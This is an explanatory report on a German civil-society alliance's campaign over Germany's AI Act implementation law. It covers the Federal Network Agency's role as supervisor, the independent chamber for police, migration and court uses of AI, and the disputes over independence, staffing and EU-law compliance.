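# Bündnis F5's demands for Germany's AI Act implementation law

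## The alliance and the law it wanted to shape

Bündnis F5 is an alliance of five German civil-society organisations that work on digital policy. From 2024 it pressed for stronger protection of fundamental rights in Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in German KI-Verordnung or KI-VO). The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the German law in June 2026, and it has been in force since 29 July 2026. Its core is an act on AI market surveillance and innovation support, known as the KI-MIG.

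### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly. National parliaments do not have to turn it into domestic law, and they cannot change its bans or its requirements for risky systems. The German government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) puts the compliance cost for companies and citizens at zero because all their obligations already follow from the regulation. The decisions left to member states mostly concern enforcement, such as who checks a police force's face-recognition software and on whose instructions.

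Article 70 of the AI Act required each member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025, and to make one of its market surveillance authorities the single point of contact. A notifying authority licenses the testing bodies that assess certain systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order corrections or fines. In Germany, the powers of these authorities include entering business premises during office hours and inspecting systems remotely.

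The term comes from product safety, where such authorities take dangerous goods off the market. Victor Monsees and Carolin Fuß, two legal researchers, point out in *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) that the AI Act is built as a product safety law but also meant to protect fundamental rights, because AI can affect those rights in ways that earlier technologies could not. Much of the later German dispute stems from this dual purpose, because a regulator experienced in markets and technical networks is not obviously the right one to judge intrusions into people's rights.

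Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that already enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies, demand the documentation of high-risk systems when they need it for their work. Each member state had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024. The KI-MIG has rules for passing complaints to them and exchanging information with them, but it does not name them.

The third item is penalties. The AI Act sets the maximum fines for the most serious breaches, up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Article 99 requires member states to set the remaining rules, including whether public bodies can be fined, and Germany decided that they cannot. For breaches that the EU left to national law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official gazette, sets a maximum fine of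 50,000 euros. Operators risk that fine if they skip a mandatory assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights or fail to give affected people the explanation they are owed under the AI Act.

Most of these arrangements exist for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose use the AI Act lists as a serious risk to safety or rights. One group covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review, a legal news service, gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The other group covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. High-risk systems must meet extra requirements, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and a conformity assessment.

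### Five members and a small budget

Bündnis F5 has five members: AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making; the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings strategic civil rights lawsuits; the Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland, which campaigns for open data and open government; Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German section of Reporters Without Borders; and Wikimedia Deutschland, which supports the German-language Wikipedia. The name refers to the F5 key, which reloads a web page. In the alliance's entry in the lobby register for the Bundestag and the federal government, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the members say they want a restart in digital policy, with the common good at the centre.

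The alliance has been on the register since March 2022, and its means are small. For 2025 it reported lobbying costs of between 10,001 and 20,000 euros, no donations, no membership fees and no public grants above 10,000 euros. It named eleven people who lobby on its behalf but gave their combined working time as 0.00 full-time posts. Presumably the member organisations pay their salaries and they do the alliance's work alongside their other duties, so the figure understates the effort behind the campaign, though it is a fair measure of the alliance's own resources. The alliance covers twenty legislative projects with these resources, including the AI Act, e-book lending in libraries and the law on the foreign intelligence service.

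The alliance filed its entry on the implementation law on 26 June 2024, before the AI Act had entered into force. The first version was titled *KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz* (2024), "AI Act implementation law", and stood until 8 July 2025. By August 2026 the title had become *Grundrechtsschutz in dem KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz stärken* (2026), which adds the aim of strengthening fundamental-rights protection. The wording of the description did not change. In it, the alliance credits the EU with recognising that AI can endanger fundamental rights, the rule of law and democratic processes, but complains of "serious deficits" in the final compromise, above all in the effective protection of those rights. On 1 August 2026, three days after the German law had taken effect, the text still described its implementation as "coming".

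According to the entry's description, AlgorithmWatch works to close gaps and clear up ambiguities, both at EU level and in Germany. The choice of name matters for establishing what the alliance itself demanded, since the alliance writes in its own name elsewhere in the register. For example, a separate entry in its name calls for an AI transparency register, a public list of the AI systems that public bodies use.

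The August 2026 version of the register entry has no position paper under the implementation law, although the alliance did attach papers to other projects, including fifteen pages on the EU's proposed scanning of private messages for child abuse material and two papers on a commission to review the state's surveillance powers. This is weak evidence that the alliance had no joint paper on the law, since the entry may be incomplete. But it fits the rest of the record, in which the joint papers are general and only AlgorithmWatch signed the detailed demands on supervision. The other four members may well agree with every one of those demands.

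### From the first draft to the law gazette

A German federal law usually begins as a ministerial draft (Referentenentwurf), which a ministry sends out for comment. The cabinet then adopts a government bill (Regierungsentwurf) and sends it to parliament. The AI Act implementation law went through the ministerial draft stage twice.

The previous government's economy and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) wrote the first version, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, which dates from December 2024 according to Monsees and Fuß. An early election and a change of government followed. Under the German rule of discontinuity, proposals that one Bundestag has not adopted do not carry over to the next. The new government started again, and its newly created digital ministry (BMDS) wrote its own draft, also titled *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), with a working date of 11 September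 2025.

By then the EU deadline of 2 August 2025 had passed. Hessen, one of the sixteen federal states (Länder), pointed this out in its comments on the draft and saw an urgent need to act. Monsees and Fuß blame the delay partly on the change of government. That can't explain all of it, since a cabinet-approved bill took more than five months after the ministry's draft to reach the Bundestag. The ministry received 57 responses to its consultation, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a note on the cabinet's approval.

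The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to same-day comments by the digital industry association Bitkom (*AI Act kommt nach Deutschland*, 2026) and the chambers of commerce association DIHK (*Cabinet Decision on the EU AI Regulation*, 2026). Two days later the government sent it as especially urgent to the Bundesrat, the chamber through which the Länder governments take part in federal legislation. The bill reached the Bundestag on 9 March. The government expected it to cost public administration about 49 million euros a year, two thirds of it for the Länder and municipalities. It also expected 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the regulator for energy, telecoms, post and rail, which was to become the main market surveillance authority.

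In a speech to parliament, published in the government's bulletin on 20 March, the digital minister defended the bill, arguing that if Germany regulated away every risk from the outset, others would set the standards (Bundesregierung, 2026). A committee hearing followed on 23 March, and the Bundesrat issued its opinion on 27 March. The government's reply to the Länder reached the Bundestag in a paper of 1 April (Bundesregierung, 2026). The process then slowed, and in late May the bill was still, as Monsees and Fuß put it, "mired in the legislative consultation process".

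In June, the responsible committee recommended adopting the law with amendments and proposed a resolution asking the government to check regularly how efficient and practical the Federal Network Agency's advice services are. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for this resolution in committee, Die Linke voted against it, and the AfD and the Greens abstained. The plenary took up the law on the evening of 11 June, and the next morning ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that it had passed.

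The Bundestag made only small changes to § 2 of the government's March 2026 bill for the KI-MIG, which assigns each kind of AI system to a supervisory authority. It exempted certain commercial brokers from one rule on financial supervision, gave the finance ministry a say over enforcement against a public-sector pension fund, and allowed the Länder to name joint contact points for media cases. It did not change the paragraph that sets up an independent chamber for AI in especially sensitive state uses, so any influence civil society had on that question came before March 2026.

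The Bundesrat let the law pass in July, and the TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, welcomed this on 10 July in *KI-MIG*. The law did not need the Bundesrat's consent. Its opening formula in the Bundesgesetzblatt refers only to a decision of the Bundestag, and an objection by the Länder would have delayed the law but would not necessarily have stopped it. The federal president signed it on 22 July, the gazette published it on 28 July, and it took effect on 29 July, four days short of a year after the EU's deadline. The Federal Network Agency announced the same day that it was taking up its new role with immediate effect.

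### The high-risk duties now start later

The AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That would have left the German authorities less than a week to prepare after the German law entered into force on 29 July. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), had amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July.

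| High-risk AI systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists these dates in its comparison of the old and new rules, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same December date for the stand-alone systems. The postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations, according to the law firm, but it does not pause the whole AI Act. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and 2 August 2026 remains the general date of application for provisions without a date of their own, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).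 Member states have until 2 August 2027 to start running at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where developers can try out AI systems.

Latecomers like Germany contributed to the postponement. In the second recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justify the changes partly by the late arrival of technical standards and partly by the "delayed establishment" of governance and conformity assessment at national level, without singling out any country.

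For the uses that most concerned the fundamental-rights organisations, the delay means that Germany has its supervisors about sixteen months before most of the rules they are to enforce take effect. It also means that the government's first evaluation of the new supervisory structure, which § 19 of the KI-MIG requires within 18 months, is due by the end of January 2028, only about eight weeks after the requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply. A second evaluation, due within three years of the law's entry into force, must take account of the views of civil-society organisations and will be the first to draw on any real experience of high-risk supervision.

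## The case for independent supervision and the case for the Federal Network Agency

Germany could have given general AI supervision to the data protection authorities, the Länder or an entirely new body instead of the Federal Network Agency, an infrastructure regulator. Bündnis F5, an alliance of civil-rights groups, did not address this choice in its three joint papers from 2024. AlgorithmWatch, which handled the AI Act for the alliance, accepted the agency for most purposes and disagreed with the government mainly over who should control sensitive uses of AI by the state, and over money.

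### The joint papers name no AI regulator

The alliance wrote the first paper for the digital ministers of the Länder, who first met as a conference on 19 April 2024. For AI in public offices, Bündnis F5 (2024) asked for fundamental rights impact assessments at every stage of introducing and using a system, and for a transparency register across the Länder. It also wanted associations to be able to sue over algorithmic discrimination, because the people affected often do not notice it. These measures would make it easier to hold the state to account for its AI, whichever authority enforced the AI Act.

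In the same paper the alliance urged the ministers to overcome "Kleinstaaterei", the splitting of policy among many small jurisdictions, and gave data protection as one example. The government later made a similar argument against leaving AI supervision to the Länder. The alliance was writing about digital policy in general, not endorsing a central AI regulator, but its criticism suggests that it did not value decentralised supervision for its own sake.

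In the second paper, which set out positions for the 2024 European election, Bündnis F5 criticised the AI Act for leaving gaps in protection, above all in law enforcement, the military and migration, and said ambitious implementation would be decisive. It wanted independent outside audits of AI systems and expert, well-equipped oversight bodies. It named two European bodies, the AI Office (the European Commission's unit for the AI Act) and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.

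On platforms, the alliance went further and wanted the Commission to ensure that every national coordinator for digital services, the authority responsible for the EU's platform law, is independent of both state and business. Germany's coordinator is part of the Federal Network Agency, so the demand applied to one branch of that agency. The alliance did not extend this demand to AI supervision in the paper's AI chapter, although it would be natural to do so.

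The third paper, *Für eine gerechte, nachhaltige und sichere Digitalpolitik*, contains Bündnis F5's recommendations for the 2025 federal election. The alliance sent it to the parliamentary groups on 29 November 2024. The paper's AI demands cover sustainability reports over a system's whole life cycle, stricter EU merger control and a say for employees when algorithms manage their work. The alliance also asked for wider powers for the federal data protection commissioner, but these were for overseeing the intelligence services. The AI Act had been in force for almost four months and Germany had yet to choose its supervisor, so the paper would have been an obvious place for a joint position on who that should be.

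### AlgorithmWatch's conditions

The choice of supervisor came up as early as 15 May 2024, at a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on how much room the AI Act leaves to national law. The Bundestag transcript lists Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, AlgorithmWatch's deputy head of policy and advocacy, among the experts. According to a summary by IEU Monitoring (2024), he and Ehrig, who spoke for the consumer organisations, both called for bans on biometric identification in public places. Ehrig also thought it logical to consider the Federal Network Agency seriously as the supervisor, given how many digital tasks it was already taking on. This was more than a year before the digital ministry proposed the agency in its own draft.

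Sombetzki (2025) responded to that draft for AlgorithmWatch in October 2025, in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*. She welcomed the plan for a central, coordinating contact point at the agency. She also welcomed the coordination and competence centre (KoKIVO) that the ministry wanted to set up there, since so many German authorities would be involved in AI supervision. In a footnote, she went beyond the draft and suggested pooling resources in the long run to enforce most of the new digital laws together.

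She argued that the agency has experience in coordinating other authorities, but that when the state itself uses high-risk systems, the supervisor's independence and expertise in fundamental rights matter most. She pointed out that the agency's advisory council only proposes candidates for president and vice-president, and that the federal government makes the final decision. She proposed giving the data protection authorities a role in sensitive areas such as policing and migration, but did not ask the government to take general supervision away from the agency.

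Sombetzki also pressed for speed. Germany had no authority that could take complaints about breaches of the AI Act's bans, so nobody could enforce them effectively. This gap had lasted almost 18 months by the time the German law took effect. Building a new regulator would have made it longer, so AlgorithmWatch's criticism of the delay also supports the case for the Federal Network Agency.

In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, written in March 2026 for the Bundestag's hearing on the government bill, Sombetzki (2026) repeated both the welcome and the objection. She criticised the bill for concentrating on cooperation between authorities and promoting innovation, and wanted the state to take visible responsibility for its own high-risk systems as well.

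Both submissions also make a smaller demand, that § 9 of the KI-MIG name the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency among the bodies that supervisors must involve. The drafters had mentioned the agency only in the explanatory memorandum. Sombetzki wanted it named in the law because equality bodies depend on the market surveillance authorities to cooperate when they use their inspection rights under Article 77. The demand failed, and the version in the Bundesgesetzblatt names only the data protection authorities, the cartel office and the authority for cybersecurity in products. The list is open-ended, so supervisors may still involve the anti-discrimination agency.

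### The government's reasons

In the explanatory memorandum to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government proposed building on existing structures to implement the AI Act in a way that favours innovation and keeps bureaucracy low. Authorities that already check a product's safety would also check the AI in it, so that manufacturers would not have to deal with two sets of inspectors. The Federal Network Agency would supervise AI wherever no suitable authority existed, and would share its AI expertise with the other authorities.

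The government considered a single authority for all AI systems, if necessary through a treaty with the Länder. It rejected the idea mainly for lack of time, writing that it could not have completed the process by the implementation deadline. This argument is weak as stated, because the deadline had passed seven months before the bill reached the Bundestag. A stronger argument would be that a treaty among seventeen governments would have left the AI Act's bans without an enforcer for even longer.

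It also considered leaving all supervision to the Länder, but objected that companies need the same rules to mean the same thing everywhere, for legal certainty and for business across borders. This is a stronger point, at least for private companies, since a firm that sells recruitment software nationwide could otherwise face sixteen interpretations of adequate human oversight.

For the sensitive state uses, it considered existing independent authorities such as the federal data protection commissioner. It expected disputes over responsibilities, diverging interpretations of the AI Act and competition for scarce AI specialists. It also argued that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation, whereas the AI Act protects those rights but aims mainly at uniform market rules and legal certainty that promote innovation.

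Much of the disagreement is about that last claim. Article 1 of the AI Act lists both the internal market and a high level of protection for fundamental rights as aims, without ranking them. AlgorithmWatch cited the second aim in both of its submissions. If the two aims have equal weight, the data protection authorities' focus on rights counts in their favour, and the government's argument shows only that each candidate authority lacks half of the necessary experience.

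The arguments about uniformity and scarce specialists also count against the government's design. The law spreads AI supervision over product safety authorities, financial regulators and the Länder, which will all need AI specialists and have to interpret the AI Act. The government intends the KoKIVO to address both problems.

The government and AlgorithmWatch were closer on the general direction than the dispute suggests. The government plans to give the Federal Network Agency more digital tasks, including supervision of the EU's Data Act, which regulates access to data from connected products. This resembles the pooling Sombetzki proposed in her footnote.

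The AI industry also supported the arrangement. In *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, welcomed even the independent chamber for sensitive uses, because it expected specialised and organisationally independent supervision to bring consistent enforcement and legal certainty. Support for independence therefore extended beyond civil society, although the association wanted it for predictability. The government states in the memorandum that it evaluated the submissions it received and that none of them substantially determined the content of the bill.

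### What "independent" requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but does not specify what they must be independent from. On a strict reading, a supervisor may not take instructions from a ministry and needs its own budget. On a looser reading, officials need only decide on the evidence, have no stake in the outcome and treat like cases alike.

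The rest of the AI Act favours the modest reading. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions, which include freedom from instructions and a separate budget. This provision would add little if Article 70 already required as much of every supervisor. Europäische Kommission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024) also supports this reading. In these written answers for the May 2024 hearing, the Commission told the Bundestag that the AI Act generally leaves member states free to organise supervision according to their own needs and laws.

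Germany has used that freedom by legally barring only the independent chamber (UKIM) from seeking or accepting instructions. The federal government considered making the whole agency independent but decided that a chamber was the best compromise between the legal requirements and what was practicable. The digital ministry has Fachaufsicht over the agency's other AI work, which means it can direct how the agency uses its discretion as well as check that it obeys the law. The additional money comes from the ministry's budget. General AI supervision in Germany therefore fails both tests of the demanding reading, though it probably satisfies Article 70.

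The digital ministry's power to instruct the supervisor may matter little for a private company's recruitment software, because the ministry has no obvious interest in the outcome. It matters more when a federal authority is the user, because the ministry also promotes AI within the federal administration. For instance, it runs the "Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten", an online marketplace that shows authorities what AI could do for them. Software that helps a federal authority decide who receives benefits is also high-risk, but it is outside the chamber's remit. AlgorithmWatch's submissions mentioned the marketplace only as a poor substitute for a transparency register, and its demands for independence did not address this gap in the chamber's remit.

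The federal tax administration is even better protected from enforcement. If the agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaching the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the agreement of the finance ministry, to which that authority belongs. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, but if they have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry. The government had constitutional grounds for treating tax differently, since market surveillance must not interfere with the tax authorities' work or breach tax secrecy, but the arrangement means that a ministry can end up judging its own administration.

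### Who supervises what

The agency is the default authority, and § 2 of the KI-MIG lists the exceptions.

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Systems that the law does not assign elsewhere, such as a company's recruitment software | Federal Network Agency |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | The federal or state authority that already checks the product |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial business | In most cases BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
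| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, except those of state and municipal bodies | UKIM, the independent chamber at the agency |
| AI of state and municipal bodies | The authority that each Land designates |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | The authority that each Land designates |

The exception for state and municipal bodies is the largest one affecting AI in public administration. The Länder and municipalities run the schools, most of the police and much of the welfare system. Under the law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, each Land decides who supervises the AI these bodies use. AlgorithmWatch's arguments about the federal agency's independence do not apply to these systems, so anyone who wants independent supervision of them has to persuade sixteen separate state parliaments.

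The Länder wanted more centralisation for products. The Bundesrat's opinion on the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), proposed making the Federal Network Agency responsible for AI in products under EU safety law as well. The Bundestag kept the existing product authorities. Disagreement over centralisation therefore did not simply divide the federal government from the Länder.

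Under § 5, the KoKIVO coordinates these authorities' work, advises them on complex decisions when they ask for help, and promotes common answers to legal questions that concern all of them. The Bundestag strengthened the centre somewhat by also having it provide training and recommendations for inspections and allowing it to set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities on AI. But § 5 gives it no power to overrule another authority. If a Land interprets the AI Act differently, the centre can try to persuade it, and the courts may have to settle any disagreement that remains.

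The agency has several roles besides market surveillance. On 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was now also Germany's single point of contact and complaints office for the AI Act. Its president, Klaus Müller, promised to ensure "security and protection of basic rights" in the new role. The law also requires the agency to promote innovation. It must run a regulatory sandbox, offer guidance to small companies and, if the responsible ministry pays, advise public bodies on whether a system counts as high-risk. If the agency has advised a public body that its system is not high-risk, it may find it awkward to reach the opposite conclusion later as supervisor. The duty to publish the main reasons for such advice is a useful safeguard.

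### Staff and evaluation

AlgorithmWatch could not judge the agency's resources in October 2025 because the ministerial draft did not break them down. The government bill did, and Sombetzki compared its figures with those in an earlier version from August 2025. The number of specialist posts had fallen from 99.7 to 33.2, and the yearly staff costs for this work from 9.79 million to 3.68 million euros. She warned the Bundestag against budgeting too tightly.

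The government's estimate of 43 posts consists of these 33.2 and 9.8 for support functions such as personnel and IT management. Of the specialists, 23 are in the highest grade of the civil service. They have to enforce the AI Act, handle complaints, represent Germany in EU bodies, staff the KoKIVO and run the sandbox. The government concedes that the centre will need outside experts at first, since the agency's own staff often have broad knowledge but are not specialised in particular fields of AI.

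The government's budget keeps the agency's staff costs for AI at the same level every year from 2026 to 2029, subject to a later evaluation. One could argue that the lower figure is enough at the start, because most of the high-risk requirements now apply only from December 2027. But the budget includes no increase for when they take effect.

Understaffing would have a direct legal effect in at least one area, the testing of high-risk AI systems under real conditions. Companies that want to run such tests outside a sandbox must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, and the plan counts as approved if they hear nothing within 30 days. The AI Act lets member states decide whether to allow such tacit approval, and the KI Bundesverband praised Germany's choice as a strong signal against delays. The rule works well for companies and the public as long as the authority has enough staff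 to read the plans; otherwise, tests would go ahead without anyone having examined them.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires adequate resources, including staff who understand both the technology and fundamental rights. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are sufficient. In Germany, § 6 of the KI-MIG gives this task to the digital ministry, which will therefore assess the adequacy of a budget it provides itself.

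The evaluation clause offers another opportunity for change. In March 2026 the government promised an evaluation only in the explanatory memorandum and said that it might lead to an adjustment of staff numbers. The Bundestag made the evaluation a legal duty in § 19. The timing is unfortunate for staffing because the first evaluation comes so soon after the Annex III requirements begin to apply that a low caseload in the years before could look like proof that 33 specialists are enough.

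## Who supervises AI used by police, migration authorities and courts

AlgorithmWatch and the government disagreed most sharply about who should supervise the AI that police, migration authorities and courts use. Article 74(8) of the AI Act sets a special rule for these uses, which Germany implemented with an independent chamber (UKIM) inside the Federal Network Agency. AlgorithmWatch wanted the data protection authorities to supervise these uses, and the Länder doubted that the chamber complied with EU law.

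### The choice in Article 74(8)

Article 74(8) applies to four groups of high-risk AI systems from Annex III of the AI Act:

- biometric systems such as face recognition, if they serve law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy
- law enforcement tools, such as software that estimates how reliable a piece of evidence is
- migration, asylum and border control tools, such as software that helps officials examine asylum applications
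- tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and systems meant to influence how people vote

The rule also covers some private users, for example a political campaign with a system for influencing voters, although AlgorithmWatch's objections concern the state.

A member state can put these systems under its data protection authorities. Alternatively, it can designate another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680. This directive regulates how police and prosecutors handle personal data, and the four articles deal with the independence of the authorities that supervise them. These conditions matter most for the German dispute:

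- complete independence, including freedom from outside influence and instructions (Article 42)
- staff who answer only to the authority's members, and a separate, public annual budget (Article 42)
- transparent appointment by parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body (Article 43)
- members with the necessary qualifications, experience and skills, particularly in data protection (Article 43)
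- legal rules on terms of office, reappointment and incompatible jobs (Article 44)

Article 74(8) also protects judicial independence. A supervisor could presumably check whether a court's research software is accurate enough, but not whether a judge was right to rely on it in a particular case.

### The chamber from draft to law

The digital ministry's September 2025 draft already provided for the chamber in nearly its final form. The chamber's members are the president of the Federal Network Agency, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority and the president breaks ties, so one vice-president cannot outvote the president when the other is absent.

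These three people sit on the chamber because of their posts at the agency, without a separate appointment. The federal president formally appoints them to those posts. The ministry cited this, along with the rules on terms and incompatible jobs in the law governing the agency, as evidence that the chamber meets the directive's conditions. It also wanted senior members because of the importance of the rights at stake.

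The ministry modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers (Spruchkammern) the agency already has under other laws. The chamber handles whole cases, not just the final decisions, so it can open an investigation on its own initiative. It has a supporting office and uses the agency's equipment and staff, who answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The chamber may neither seek nor accept instructions. It must still report to the Bundestag every year, because the ministry saw a tension between complete independence and democratic accountability.

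The government bill of March 2026 made several changes, which the final law kept.

| | Ministerial draft, September 2025 | Government bill, March 2026, and final law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unabhängige KI-Marktüberwachungskammer (UKIM) | KI-Marktüberwachungskammer, though § 2 still describes it as independent |
| Remit | All cases under Article 74(8) | The same kinds of system, except those of state and municipal bodies |
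| Excluded checks | Individual uses of remote biometric identification | Individual uses, and the formal and substantive requirements for ordering them |
| Annual report | First report for 2026, no deadline | First report for 2026, due by 31 March of the following year |

Both substantive changes narrow the chamber's remit. The government exempted state and municipal bodies because it concluded that a federal authority may not supervise the public bodies of the Länder, which are states in their own right. The ministry had justified excluding individual uses by pointing out that courts can already review them, and it wanted to avoid contradictory decisions.

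The chamber's remit has another gap, because the version in the Bundesgesetzblatt covers only high-risk systems. If a federal police force used AI in a way that the AI Act bans, the case would apparently go to the agency's ordinary market surveillance, which the digital ministry can instruct. Article 74(8) also covers only high-risk systems, so EU law does not clearly require Germany to close this gap.

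The law fills the chamber's three seats automatically, so the chamber needed no new appointments when the law took effect in July 2026. Its supporting office does need staff. The chamber's first annual report, due by 31 March 2027, should show its staffing and early work more clearly. The report may describe few inspections, since most of the high-risk requirements will not yet apply.

### AlgorithmWatch's objections

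Sombetzki set out AlgorithmWatch's objections to the chamber in October 2025 and repeated them with few changes in March 2026.

Her first concern was the chamber's independence. The draft called the chamber completely independent but did not explain how the state would secure this, and the government has the final say over who leads the agency. She contrasted this with the federal data protection commissioner, who heads a supreme federal authority and is subject only to the law. The Bundestag elects the commissioner directly, and the office has its own section in the federal budget.

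She also doubted that the chamber's members would have the right expertise. The commissioner must have qualifications and experience in data protection, but the draft set no such requirement for the chamber. The agency's leaders divide its subjects among themselves, and one vice-president was responsible only for energy. Sombetzki pointed out that Germany had already solved this problem in its digital services law, which requires the head of the coordination office to know the business models and the legal framework.

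Both submissions also claim that the AI Act in principle gives supervision of these sensitive uses to data protection authorities. These authorities had objected in September 2025 that EU law already gave them this role.

In its October 2025 summary of recommendations, AlgorithmWatch asked only for independent and competent supervision. Sombetzki went further in the March 2026 summary, writing that the government must ensure this supervision through the data protection authorities. At the end of the detailed argument in both papers, however, AlgorithmWatch asked only that the law specify how it will secure independence and use the data protection authorities' expertise. The heading above this request begins with "instead of" the chamber, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch wanted to replace the chamber, although the request alone could be read as a proposal to improve it.

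The supervisors must involve the data protection authorities, which gives the chamber access to some of the expertise AlgorithmWatch wanted it to have. The government budgeted about one million euros a year for the federal commissioner's new tasks under the law, but the commissioner has no vote in the chamber's decisions.

### The Länder's warning and the government's reply

The chamber also had critics among the Länder governments. In the Bundesrat's opinion of 27 March 2026, they asked the federal government to examine whether it could involve the data protection authorities in setting up the chamber. They wanted to avoid infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to court for breaching EU law.

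The Bundesrat doubted whether a chamber made up of the agency's own leaders would meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the directive. It also doubted whether the chamber was the right kind of body, because Article 74(8) requires a data protection authority or an authority designated under the directive and allows no exceptions.

The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber was completely independent and met the conditions. It did not address each condition separately, so the reply does little to settle the more specific doubts about expertise and money.

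It passed over the data protection authorities mostly for practical reasons, such as their focus on fundamental rights and their inexperience with product regulation. It also argued that a body inside an existing authority can still be legally independent, provided nobody can instruct or supervise it.

### Which objections have a basis in EU law

The claim that the AI Act reserves supervision of these systems for data protection authorities is weak. Article 74(8) mentions them first, but it also allows another authority and does not rank the two options. The Bundesrat's narrower reading would give the second option almost no effect, because the authorities that member states designate under the directive are themselves data protection authorities. Germany was therefore probably free to create a different body, and the preference for data protection authorities is a matter of policy.

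The same is true of the objection to the government's influence over appointments. If the Bundestag elected the chamber's members, they would have a stronger democratic mandate and more distance from the government, but Article 43 of the directive expressly allows governments and heads of state to make appointments.

The objection about expertise is stronger. Article 43 requires every member to have the necessary skills, particularly in data protection, but the KI-MIG sets no such requirement for the agency's president and vice-presidents. The government could argue that the condition has to be adapted because an AI supervisor needs different skills from a data protection authority. Even an adapted condition would require a vice-president who works only on energy to have some relevant expertise, and the law does not ensure this.

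The directive also requires a separate, public annual budget, which may be part of the overall state budget. The KI-MIG lets the chamber use the agency's resources but gives it no budget of its own. The bill's cost estimate combines the chamber with the rest of the agency's AI market surveillance, at about 5.8 million euros a year. A later budget could fix this by giving the chamber its own line, which makes the defect easier to repair than the lack of required expertise.

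The hardest legal question is whether the chamber can be completely independent inside the agency. In a 2012 case against Austria, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that freedom from instructions was not enough to make a data protection authority completely independent. The Austrian authority's members had that freedom, but its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unlimited right to information about its work.

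The German arrangement is better in some respects. The agency's staff answer only to the chamber while working for it, and the federal police report to the interior ministry, not to the digital ministry that directs the agency's other AI work. But the president has to take direction from the digital ministry in one role and refuse it in the other, and staff may move between the chamber and the rest of the agency. The government's argument is defensible, but it seems too early for the government to treat the question as settled.

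### A face-recognition system in a railway station

Suppose the federal police want to use face recognition on recorded video from a railway station to find a suspect. This is a high-risk biometric system for law enforcement, so the chamber is responsible for supervising it. Live face recognition is subject to stricter limits.

Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside testing body before they are used. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the AI Act gives this task to the market surveillance authority. The government expects the Federal Network Agency to take it on. The agency could therefore approve a system and later have to decide whether its own approval was right.

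Once the system is running, the chamber could inspect its documentation and logs, and check whether trained people oversee the results. It would have less access where the police need to protect sources or classified information. The law allows the chamber to process such data in individual cases if its work requires it, under special confidentiality measures.

The government suggests that the agency seek technical advice from an office that assesses algorithms for security authorities. This office is part of the federal agency for information technology in the security sector, where the bill provides eight posts for the new work. The office may well have the best expertise available, but relying on it heavily would make the chamber's judgement less independent in practice.

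The chamber would look for defects in the system or in how the police generally operate it, such as an error rate that nobody has properly tested. It could not examine whether the police were entitled to search for a particular suspect. That question is for the courts and the authority that authorises the search.

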